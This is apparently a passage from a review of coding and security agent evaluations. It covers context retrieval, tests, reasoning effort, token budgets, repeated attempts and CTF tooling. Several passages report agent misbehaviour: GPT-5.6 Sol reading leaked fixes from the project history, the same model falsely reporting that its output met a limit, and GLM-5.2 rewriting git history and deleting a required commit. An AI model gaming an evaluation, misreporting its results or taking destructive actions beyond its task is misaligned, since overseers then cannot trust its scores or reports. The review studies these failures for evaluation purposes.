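For code writing, the simplest check is whether each edit applies and leaves valid code, but an edit may fail for reasons that have little to do with programming. During development of the experiments in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), 7 of 9 patches that models wrote in a standard patch format failed to apply. When the model instead gave the old text and its replacement, and a program built the patch from those, the patches applied cleanly.

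### Whether agents find the code they need

*ContextBench* (2026) uses a broader definition of needed code. Its 1,136 tasks come from four existing benchmarks and cover 66 projects in eight programming languages. The researchers favoured tasks that few agents had solved or whose fixes were spread across many files. For each task, experienced programmers started from the human fix and traced the code it depends on, keeping only what someone would need to solve the task. Their selections average four files and 460 lines. The researchers judged a selection sufficient if GPT-5, given only that code, produced at least one passing patch in several attempts. If it produced none, other annotators tried again to select the code.

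A different correct fix might depend on different code. This seems to be a minor problem, because on 82 tasks with two working fixes each, the code the two fixes needed overlapped by 95% on average.

The researchers then ran GPT-5 in five scaffolds on 500 of the tasks:

| Scaffold | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
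| Agentless | 60.9% | 35.2% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 72.6% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 73.3% | 40.0% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 71.7% | 33.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

Elaborate scaffolds barely improved the search. Prometheus, which builds a graph of the project's code, found only 3.5 percentage points more of the needed files than the shell-only mini-SWE-agent, and it found fewer of the needed lines. Its precision was less than half as high. Prometheus still had the highest pass rate, so reading irrelevant files may use extra tokens without doing much harm, but its 4-point lead over mini-SWE-agent could be due to chance. The search scores count only the code that each agent listed before submitting its patch, so an agent that used a file without listing it would lose credit.

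Agents also read needed code and then fail to use it. *ContextBench* measures this with a "usage drop", which was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. Gemini and Devstral also had the lowest pass rates. Among the four models, all run in mini-SWE-agent, those that found more of the needed files also solved more tasks. But a stronger model is probably better at every stage, so this doesn't show that better searching caused the extra successes.

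Comparing tasks within one system shows a weaker link between finding the right files and solving the task. In *Scrouting* (2026), a small model looks through the project first, and the system uses what it finds to choose a coding agent. On tasks the system went on to solve, the small model had found 57.5% of the files that the fix changed, compared with 55.2% on tasks it failed. The coding agent can still search for itself, which may explain why an incomplete first search made so little difference.

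### Giving agents the right location

To measure how much poor searching lowers repair scores, *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three repair systems that collect relevant code and then prompt a model, here DeepSeek-V3, to write a patch. The researchers gave each system the exact lines that the human fix had changed, but not the new code, and ran it on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

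| System | Own search | Correct location | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 28.0% | 40.3% | 46 | 9 |
| KGCompass | 29.3% | 43.0% | 54 | 13 |
| ExpeRepair | 32.7% | 39.0% | 43 | 24 |

All three improved, but they still failed more than half of the tasks. Most of the remaining failures were complete patches that didn't pass the tests. When Zhao and colleagues generated ten patches per task with the location supplied, at least one passed on 49% to 56% of tasks, depending on the system. The model could therefore correctly fix some tasks that it failed on a single attempt, though choosing the best of ten required knowing which patches passed.

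The effect of a correct location also depends on how the prompt presents it. In one check, Zhao and colleagues replaced the systems' own repair prompts with a common one. With that prompt, adding the location raised Agentless's score only from 35.7% to 37.0%. When they also standardised how the prompt laid out the code at that location, the score reached 51.0%. An evaluator who tried only the first version would have concluded that finding the fault hardly mattered for Agentless.

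Real agents don't receive perfect fault locations. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports that repair agents scored an average of 5.95 points higher when they received the findings of a separate search agent. That average uses the best result in each setting, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

### Giving agents the right tests

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared locations with four other kinds of help: the function calls that led to the error, the functions that the human fix uses, the tests that the fix must make pass, and the existing tests that it must not break. The study added each to SWE-agent's prompt and ran the agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench-Live, a set of newer tasks.

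The tests for the new behaviour helped most on every benchmark. The location came second on Verified but fourth on the other two, and the existing tests helped least. With all five kinds of help, agents solved at least 97% of tasks in each of the four reported combinations of model and benchmark. Current models can therefore write nearly all of these fixes when someone else has done the searching and specified the result. But the list of functions reveals part of the solution, so the 97% overstates how well they write code unaided.

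An agent can use correct tests to check its work and to learn exactly what the grader requires, which the task description may leave out. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain description of the required behaviour. The benefit fell by only 4%, so most of it came from knowing what to build. Some failures that look like poor coding are therefore due to missing information, as in the tasks that OpenAI audited.

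Agents can recover some of that information, but they often miss part of it. When Li and colleagues asked an agent to write tests for the reported problem, 20.5% of its attempts reproduced the problem fully, and another 55.5% missed some cases. In another experiment, a stronger model spent 50 steps writing tests, and a weaker one then had 70 steps to write the fix. Together they solved more tasks than the stronger model did alone in 120 steps. This suggests that working out what the code should do was a larger obstacle than writing it, although the fresh start after 50 steps may also have helped.

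### Better first drafts or better feedback

Du, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested larger pieces of programming in *SWE-Dev*. They removed functions from existing Python packages, asked models to write them again from a description, and checked the results with the packages' own tests. There are 250 Easy and 250 Hard tasks, and the original code for a Hard task averages 172 lines.

On the Hard tasks, the best model answering in a single response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 22.5%, while the best agent, Claude 4.1 Opus in OpenHands, solved 56.4%. Du and colleagues credit the agents' ability to run code, read the errors and make repairs. However, no model appears in both sets of results, and many of the agents used newer models, so the gap doesn't show what feedback contributed. The closest match is between two versions of Qwen3-30B. The older version, answering in a single response, solved 23.6%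 of Easy tasks and 8.3% of Hard ones, while the newer version, working as an agent, solved 29.7% and 6.1%. But the models answering in a single response received the relevant code, so they didn't have to search for it.

Du and colleagues compared ways of using the same model, GPT-4o-mini. On Hard tasks, a single response solved 11.1%. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, solved 20.0% with five calls. Self-consistency, which generates several answers independently and looks for agreement among them, solved 18.6% with six calls. Making more attempts therefore produced most of the gain that revision did. Neither result shows how much the model would gain from seeing test results.

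A direct way to separate drafts from feedback is to save the agent's patch just before it first runs a test, then grade both that draft and the final patch. If *D* is the pass rate of first drafts and *G* is the gain from later revisions, then

rise in pass rate = (*D*<sub>new</sub> − *D*<sub>old</sub>) + (*G*<sub>new</sub> − *G*<sub>old</sub>).

Suppose an old agent scores 20% on its first drafts and 35% after revising them, while a new agent scores 50% and then 55%. The final score rose by 20 points because better drafts added 30 and the smaller gain from revision subtracted 10. This comparison could understate how well agents can draft code if they write a rough version first because they expect to test it.

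The best evidence so far suggests that success at repairs depends more on an agent's first draft than on feedback from running code. Commercial agents solved almost as many tasks when Lin and colleagues stopped them from running the project's code. Feedback may matter more when an agent has to write hundreds of lines, since there are more places to make a mistake.

### How much code writing has improved

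Du and colleagues also tested the models in SWE-Dev on HumanEval, a benchmark of short standalone functions, which models could already write very well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.7% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt but only 12.8% of SWE-Dev's Hard tasks, even with the relevant code supplied. GPT-4o scored lower on HumanEval (88.4%) but higher on the Hard tasks (19.1%). The most common failure on SWE-Dev was leaving out functions that the description asked for. Writing a correct function is clearly a different skill from completing a large change, so a high HumanEval score is weak evidence that a model can complete one.

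Editing existing code reliably is another skill that early agents often lacked. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs on a Django task in which a formatting function loses precision on decimal numbers. The human fix changes one line. Both runs used SWE-agent, one with GPT-4 (36 steps) and the other with Claude 4 Sonnet (37 steps). GPT-4 found the right file but made 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one clean edit, checked it several times and passed.

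This pair shows why the number of steps is a poor guide to what an agent did, but it is one example that the researchers chose as an illustration. The 28 errors don't prove that GPT-4 couldn't write valid Python, because SWE-agent's original edit command replaced a range of lines, and an agent that chose the wrong range could break the file with correct code. Running GPT-4 again with a tool that needs only the old and new text would show how many of the errors came from the command. Either way, unreliable editing was an obstacle for early agents, as Yang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 Turbo also showed, so more reliable editing probably caused some of the early rise in scores.

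### Twelve small tasks that no agent solved

Some small repairs take more than reliable editing. All 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 12 of those tasks, the human fix changes no more than ten lines in a single file. Human reviewers had estimated that four of these 12 would take a programmer under 15 minutes and the other eight under an hour.

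For each of the 12 tasks, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best-performing agent's patch with the human one. The agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. They judged that in 10 tasks the agent changed the wrong part of the program or misjudged how broad the change should be. In the other two tasks, one agent abandoned a correct fix and the other used the wrong commands for formatting mathematical text.

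One of the ten involves the plotting library Matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution for display on some high-resolution screens. Saving the figure stores the doubled value and loading it doubles that value again, so the resolution grows each time the figure is saved and reloaded. The human fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The agent identified the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display.

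The agents' patches ran and passed the agents' own checks, so this is not a coding failure in the narrow sense. The agents seem to have reasoned badly about which part of the program should ensure the value is correct. But they also may not have known how Matplotlib's maintainers prefer to organise their code, and a programmer new to the project might make the same choice.

The tests may also explain some of the failures, since OpenAI found serious faults in more than half of the difficult Verified tasks it audited. In one of the ten cases, the agent made the fix that the bug report suggested, while the human fix was a redesign. The 12 tasks also averaged 2.4 tests for new behaviour, compared with 1.2 for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved.

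Supplying answers one at a time would help distinguish these explanations. An evaluator could first tell the agent which function to change. If the agent then wrote a correct fix, it could code well enough but had been choosing the wrong place to make the change. If it still failed, the evaluator could add a full description of the behaviour that the tests require. If the agent succeeded only then, that would suggest the original task had left out something it needed to know.

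## Varying reasoning and computing budget

An agent can also fail because it reasoned too little before acting or ran out of budget before it finished. Evaluators now allow far more computation per task than they did in 2023, so part of the rise in scores may come from more computation rather than better models. An evaluator can find out how much by keeping the model fixed and changing only the computation.

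### Four ways to spend more computation

| Way to spend more | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning before each action | The model's reasoning setting | Scaffold, number of attempts, and a token budget so large that it stops no run |
| More steps | The limit on steps or total tokens | Reasoning setting, one attempt per task |
| More attempts | The number of independent runs | The settings of each run, and the rule for choosing among the results |
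| Compressing old context | Whether the scaffold replaces old text with a summary | Reasoning setting and total token budget |

The reasoning setting is the hardest of these to isolate, because it also changes how many steps the agent takes. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied the setting within eight models. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls as effort increased. To measure the effect of longer thought alone, an evaluator could grade each patch as it stood after the same number of steps.

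Settings with the same name also work differently in different models. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-oss was trained to follow an effort keyword in its instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a limit by cutting the reasoning off. The "high" setting in one model is therefore not comparable with "high" in another.

The number of steps is the easiest to vary, since one long run shows what would have happened under every smaller limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by *t*. This shortcut assumes the agent doesn't adjust to its limit. If the scaffold shows the model how much budget remains, the evaluator has to run each limit separately.

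### Turning reasoning up and down

Four experiments on software and security tasks show fairly well how much the results vary. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. *SWE-Test* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 at three settings to find security weaknesses in code, with and without feedback during the run.

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) used a scaffold called DeskCheck, which makes the model reason explicitly about what the code will do at four stages of a repair, then switched off those steps and left everything else unchanged. Du and colleagues ran two variants of Kimi K2 in OpenHands on the Hard tasks of SWE-Dev: Thinking, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which doesn't.

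| Model and tasks | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, SWE-Bench Pro | 53% (steps off) | 68% (steps on) | *Enforcing Code Reasoning* |
| GLM-5.1, finding weaknesses with feedback | 25.0% (low) | 38.3% (high) | *SWE-Test* |
| GLM-5.1, finding weaknesses without feedback | 6.7% (low) | 18.3% (high) | *SWE-Test* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 76 of 89 tasks (high) | 73 of 89 tasks (xhigh) | Sun and colleagues |
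| Kimi K2, SWE-Dev Hard | 51.05% (Instruct) | 50.86% (Thinking) | Du and colleagues |

The DeskCheck result is the largest and most informative. With all the reasoning steps off, the agent did no better than mini-swe-agent, so the rest of the scaffold added nothing measurable. Restoring the steps one at a time raised the score to 56%, 58%, 61% and 68%. The last and biggest gain came from making the model work out inputs and expected outputs before it wrote tests. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents often fail because they don't know exactly what the code should do. But the researchers restored the steps in only one order, so the final step might have added less if it had come first.

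The gains for GLM-5.1 are less certain. Each figure comes from 60 trials, so the standard error of the difference is about 8 points with feedback and 6 points without. Medium effort without feedback scored 3.3%, below low effort, but the difference is only two trials.

At xhigh effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, and failed eight that it had solved. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues stress that models often fail tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, but they ran each agentic task only once per setting. When they checked with four runs per task on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The extra effort brought no visible gain here, but the result is not good evidence that it did harm.

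The Kimi comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers train the two variants differently. With 250 tasks, it could also miss a true difference of several points in either direction. Du and colleagues suggest that reasoning is most useful when an agent can run code and see the result. Their two agents could do both, but the one with reasoning had no advantage.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort settings on two large programming tasks. The model earned full marks every time, while the cost of one task rose from $1.00 to $4.79. Since the scores had no room to rise, the researchers rightly decline to conclude that effort doesn't matter. The test was also useful because identical failures at all five settings had earlier led them to two faults in the grader.

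### Why more reasoning can mislead or fail to help

Leaked solutions can make reasoning look more valuable than it is. In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, GPT-5.6 Sol read the accepted fix in the project history on 15.9% of tasks at low reasoning effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its pass rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower in the corrected environment at their highest effort setting. An evaluator who compared effort settings only in the original environment would have credited better reasoning with some of the gain that came from reading the fix more often.

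Higher effort also leads agents to check their work more, but the checks may miss the errors that make them fail. On one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to remove secrets from a project. GLM-5.2 passed in a lower-effort run. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it failed because it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit that the grader required. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported in its highest-effort run that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the grader's check of that limit.

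Turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily save computation either. On tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. The model had to reread its growing record at every call, which cost more than the reasoning would have. Under a tight token limit, the version without reasoning could therefore score lower only because it runs out of tokens first.

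### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%.

Real agents usually gain much less from extra attempts, because a 30% pass rate is an average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of 100 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 60. Its pass rate is 30%, but with five attempts per task it solves only about 39% of the tasks at least once, because extra attempts help only with the 20 uncertain ones.

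The evaluator should therefore estimate pass@k for each task and then average. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs on a task, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. With 3 successes in 12 runs, for example, 126 of the 792 possible groups of five contain none, so pass@5 is 84%.

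In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated attempts solved far fewer tasks than the simple formula predicts. They compared one run of 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro with ten runs of 3 million each. The single run solved 67.3% of tasks on average across six models, and the ten shorter runs together solved 70.1%. By the formula, ten runs would solve 97% even if each had only a 30% chance on every task.

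Those figures also assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A CTF agent can usually do this itself, since submitting the flag shows whether it's right. A software agent can't see the hidden tests, so it must choose one of its patches to submit. If it chooses at random from five attempts that each have a 30% chance of being correct, its chance of success is still 30%. If it picks a correct patch 60% of the time when there is one, its chance rises to about 50%, compared with the 83% chance that at least one of the five is correct.

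Choosing the correct patch is hard because most wrong patches pass the agent's own tests, as Lin and colleagues found. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on a broad set of tasks and found that agents often produced a correct answer in one of several attempts but failed to select it. An evaluator should report pass@k separately from the score of the patch that the agent chose.

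Revising an answer within one run partly avoids this problem. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit as often as they liked and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, later submissions added 12.7 points when agents weren't told whether each patch was correct and 16.0 when they were. Agents on this benchmark tended to keep a correct patch once they had one, so the gain didn't depend on an outside judge to pick the best. Nearly all of the gain came within three or four submissions.

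Retrying at higher effort only after a failure can also save money. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest if an outside check rejected the result. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 88.6% of tasks with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and the total cost was 17.4% lower. However, the method allows a second attempt after a reliable check, while the fixed setting allows only one attempt. A fair test of starting at low effort would give the fixed setting a retry too. When the models instead had to choose an effort level from the task description, they did not consistently do better than random choice.

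### Longer runs on software tasks

More steps help a software agent up to a point, and published tests often already allow enough. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, raising the limit on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points, and raising it on Terminal-Bench from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. The gains are larger when the starting limit is lower. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

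Whether a curve has flattened is partly a matter of definition. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit)/log<sub>10</sub> 2.

The measure is the number of points a score would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the recent rate continued. A gain below 1 point counts as a plateau. A rise from 60.0% to 60.6% over the last doubling corresponds to 2 points per tenfold increase, so it counts as continued growth, though 0.6 points may not justify doubling the budget. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, while results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

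An evaluator can use a fixed total budget for one long run or several short ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs scored higher than one long run only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Below that, the short runs ended before they could get far enough. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern over budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. A single session could at first improve faster than independent attempts would, but its improvement later slowed, at a point that varied between agents and tasks. Newer models tend to gain less from splitting the budget. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run even at the highest total tested.

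### Compressing old context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long run needs a way to shorten its record. The usual method is compaction, in which the model writes a summary and the scaffold replaces the older text with it. McFadyen and colleagues compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

Compaction also makes a token budget last longer. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole record at every step, it will have read about 1,000 × *n*² tokens after *n* steps. A budget of 2.5 million tokens therefore runs out after about 50 steps, when the record is only 100,000 tokens long. If the scaffold cuts the record to 10,000 tokens each time it reaches 50,000, each call reads about 30,000 tokens on average, and the same budget lasts for more than 80 steps.

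Turning compaction on under a fixed token budget therefore allows more steps but may lose information. To separate these effects, an evaluator could compare runs with and without compaction twice, once with equal tokens and once with equal steps. None of the large budget studies did this. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in every run, so their curves show what larger budgets achieve with compaction on.

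Some indirect evidence suggests that agents do worse when they lose information. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents have to train other language models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium effort. High effort used almost twice as many tokens and caused more frequent compaction, which the researchers believe lowered its score, though they didn't test this by changing the compaction alone. GPT-5.3 Codex improved at high effort even though it used 2.8 times as many tokens, so frequent compaction may hurt only some models. Yang and colleagues' test of SWE-agent with its full history suggested that keeping everything may also hurt.

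### What larger budgets buy on security tasks

Security agents seem to benefit more from long runs than software agents do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and the security company Irregular with budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's CTF tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

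AISI measured progress within a single long task, the 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones, by counting the steps completed as token use grew to 100 million. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Both the average and the chance of finishing depended on the token budget, and AISI reports that no model finished the whole chain with a budget below 30 million tokens.

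Sample sizes change partway along some of these curves. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so a bend in its curve near 10 million could be due to which runs continued. Plotting only those five runs from the start would avoid this problem.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton University, examines how much a small, fixed computing budget could help an attacker. The budget was eight hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and cost under $36. The baseline agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, solved 58% of 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles written for high-school students, in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. The extra computing raised its score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to over 81%.

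Having the model rewrite its own task prompt after each failed attempt was the most effective use of the budget. This worked better than simply trying again, because the agent could avoid an approach that had already failed. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds also helped, but with diminishing returns because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

Part of the 40% comes from comparing many attempts with one. That comparison is reasonable for a task such as reverse engineering a file, which an attacker can restart as often as needed, but it would be misleading for a login page that locks the account after several failures. Wei and colleagues therefore report single-attempt scores for targets where earlier actions affect later attempts.

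### How budgets distort trends

When evaluators test a newer model with a larger budget, its score can rise because the model is better and because it had more tokens. A crossed comparison of models and budgets separates these effects, as in this invented example:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| New model | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
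| Gain from the model | 20 points | 39 points | |

The score rises by 45 points in total. Giving the old model the new budget adds 6 points, and changing only the model adds 20. The other 19 come from the interaction between the two changes, because the new model makes better use of the extra tokens.

Plotting each model's score against its budget separates the effect of the model from the effect of the budget. Moving along one model's curve shows how its score changes as the budget grows. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in score at the same budget, and the horizontal gap is the difference in budget needed to reach the same score. Budget can be measured in tokens or in money, but prices change over time and differ between models, so two models can have similar curves on one scale and very different curves on the other.

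The real results resemble the invented ones. When AISI and Irregular gave older and newer models the same larger budgets, the older models improved, but by less than the newer ones. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of five models, stopped improving well short of the end. More tokens alone would not have made the older agents perform as well as the newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved more CTF tasks, more consistently and with fewer tokens.

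Giving every model the same token budget removes the distortion caused by unequal budgets, but it can put newer models at a disadvantage. In the two task suites AISI examined, a task that takes a human ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and only newer models have a chance of solving those. AISI says its standard limit understates what the latest models can do.

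For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. One recent model's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when only the budget changed. That sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, which would look like a year of progress in models on a trend that doubles every 4.7 months.

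Evaluators can't always run an old model again, but its transcripts may show whether the budget limited its score. If most of its failed runs ended at the limit, the old score probably understates the model's ability. If they ended with a wrong answer, a larger limit would have changed little unless the agent had also received feedback or another attempt. When agents on the two software benchmarks learned whether each submission was correct, only 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs used up their tokens, compared with 13.2% of Terminal-Bench runs.

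## What helps agents on capture-the-flag and reverse-engineering tasks

Larger budgets raise scores more on security tasks than on repairs, so other findings about repairs may not apply to security tasks either. Security agents need some different tools, and many of the experiments with those tools date from 2024, when models still failed most professional-level CTFs.

### How security tasks differ from software repair

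A CTF may give an agent only a server's address, some files and an instruction to capture the flag, whereas a repair task starts with a description of the fault. The agent therefore has to find the weakness before it can exploit it. It also learns less from failed attempts. An agent partway through a repair can run the project's tests to see which ones still fail, but an attack that is nearly right is often rejected in the same way as one that is completely wrong.

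Success is easier to confirm, however, which makes repeated attempts more useful on CTFs.

Many CTFs also require specialist programs, some of which are interactive, meaning they repeatedly wait for a command and print its result. A simple scaffold that runs each command separately can't keep such a session open, so the agent may fail even if the model can generate the right commands.

### What disassemblers, decompilers and debuggers give a model

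A compiled program consists of machine instructions stored as numbers, usually without the names and comments that help people read source code. A disassembler prints those instructions as text. A decompiler reconstructs loops, conditions and functions from them, although it can't recover the original names. A debugger runs the program and pauses it on request so the user can see the values in memory.

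Suppose a program scrambles the user's password and compares the result with a stored value. A disassembler might show the scrambling as 60 instructions, and a decompiler as a six-line loop. A debugger could show the scrambled form of one guess. The model still has to understand the scrambling and write a script that reverses it, so even this small puzzle takes tool use, code reading and code writing.

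Government evaluators have routinely supplied such tools. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. For the security tasks, they gave every model Ghidra, a disassembler and decompiler, along with a shell, Python and file-editing commands. On the 40 Cybench tasks, o1 solved 35% per attempt and 45% within ten attempts (pass@10), while the best comparison model reached 30% and 35%. Because every model had Ghidra throughout, access to it can't explain o1's lead, and the results don't show how much it helped.

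### Tool and scaffold experiments from 2024

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, built Project Naptime to help language models reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher. It gave the model a code browser, Python and a debugger, according to the technology news site Cloud Wars. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that Naptime raised scores on a set of tests from Meta from 5% to 100% for buffer overflows (faults that let data spill past the memory reserved for it) and from 24% to 76% for harder memory faults. The paper also mentions that Naptime used repeated attempts, and its design principles included giving the model room to reason, so the scores can't show how much of the gain came from the debugger.

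EnIGMA, a scaffold from the same year, let agents use interactive programs. It solved 72 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research doubted that agents needed such tools. They banned interactive programs and solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) with a plain agent. GPT-4o wrote a thought before each command, in the ReAct format, and o1-preview wrote a plan partway through the run. The agent had up to 30 turns and five attempts per task.

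The gap between 72% and 95% is partly due to the two scores covering different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its 72 successes are 85% of the remaining tasks, and the gap shrinks from 23 points to about 10. The plain agent's five attempts may explain some of the remaining gap. The comparison still shows that an agent could do very well on these puzzles without interactive tools.

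Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of their agent at a time:

| Change to the plain agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 | 10 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No added programs or code packages | 78 | 3 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
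| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Structured output forces the model's reply into a fixed format, so that the scaffold can reliably read the command or flag. Removing it lowered scores more than removing all the added security programs. The two safety institutes had a similar problem with an early version of o1, which had trouble formatting its tool calls. They adjusted their prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some of what looks like weak security skill can therefore be a failure to write commands in a form the scaffold can read.

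The smaller losses in the table may be due to chance. If two versions were equally good and differed on only three tasks, all three would favour the same version a quarter of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the loss from switching to GPT-4o-mini. The full agent failed only four tasks, so the weaker one can have solved at most four that the full agent failed, and must have failed between 10 and 14 that the full agent solved. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur at most about 3% of the time. For structured output, the probability is between 1% and 8%, depending on how many tasks changed in each direction.

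Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but they never tested the final agent without it. The six changes to the final agent that kept GPT-4o as the model reduced the number of tasks solved by 23 in total. But an early, simpler version of the agent with GPT-4o solved only 43 tasks, even with ten attempts at each, which is 38 fewer than the final version. ReAct may account for much of the difference, but the final agent also kept a longer record of its run, and the components may have reinforced one another.

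They also checked for contamination, because an agent sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks. When they asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Without those nine tasks, the pass rate is still about 95%. This check would miss cases where an agent remembered how to solve a task but not its flag.

### What Cybench's subtasks show about planning

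The subtask questions for each Cybench puzzle end with "What is the flag?". In guided mode, an agent answers the questions in order, but only the last answer counts toward its guided score. Evaluators can therefore compare that score directly with the unguided score, for which the agent has to find the flag without the subtask questions. The subtask score is the share of questions the agent answers correctly.

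If agents failed mainly because they couldn't plan, a list of questions in the right order should have helped them a great deal. In single attempts by eight models, it hardly did:

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
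| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

With guidance, the average rose from 9.7% to 10.9%, a gain of about half a task out of 40. Even that gain could come from extra steps. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task without guidance and five per question with it, so the guided agent had 25 steps on a task with five questions.

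The subtask scores are much higher than the guided scores, so agents could often answer questions about a puzzle without being able to finish it. On the hardest task, which the first human team took almost 25 hours to solve, the questions indicated the right kind of attack, but no model carried it out. Guidance did help agents solve some longer tasks. No model working without it solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o solved a 52-minute task with guidance.

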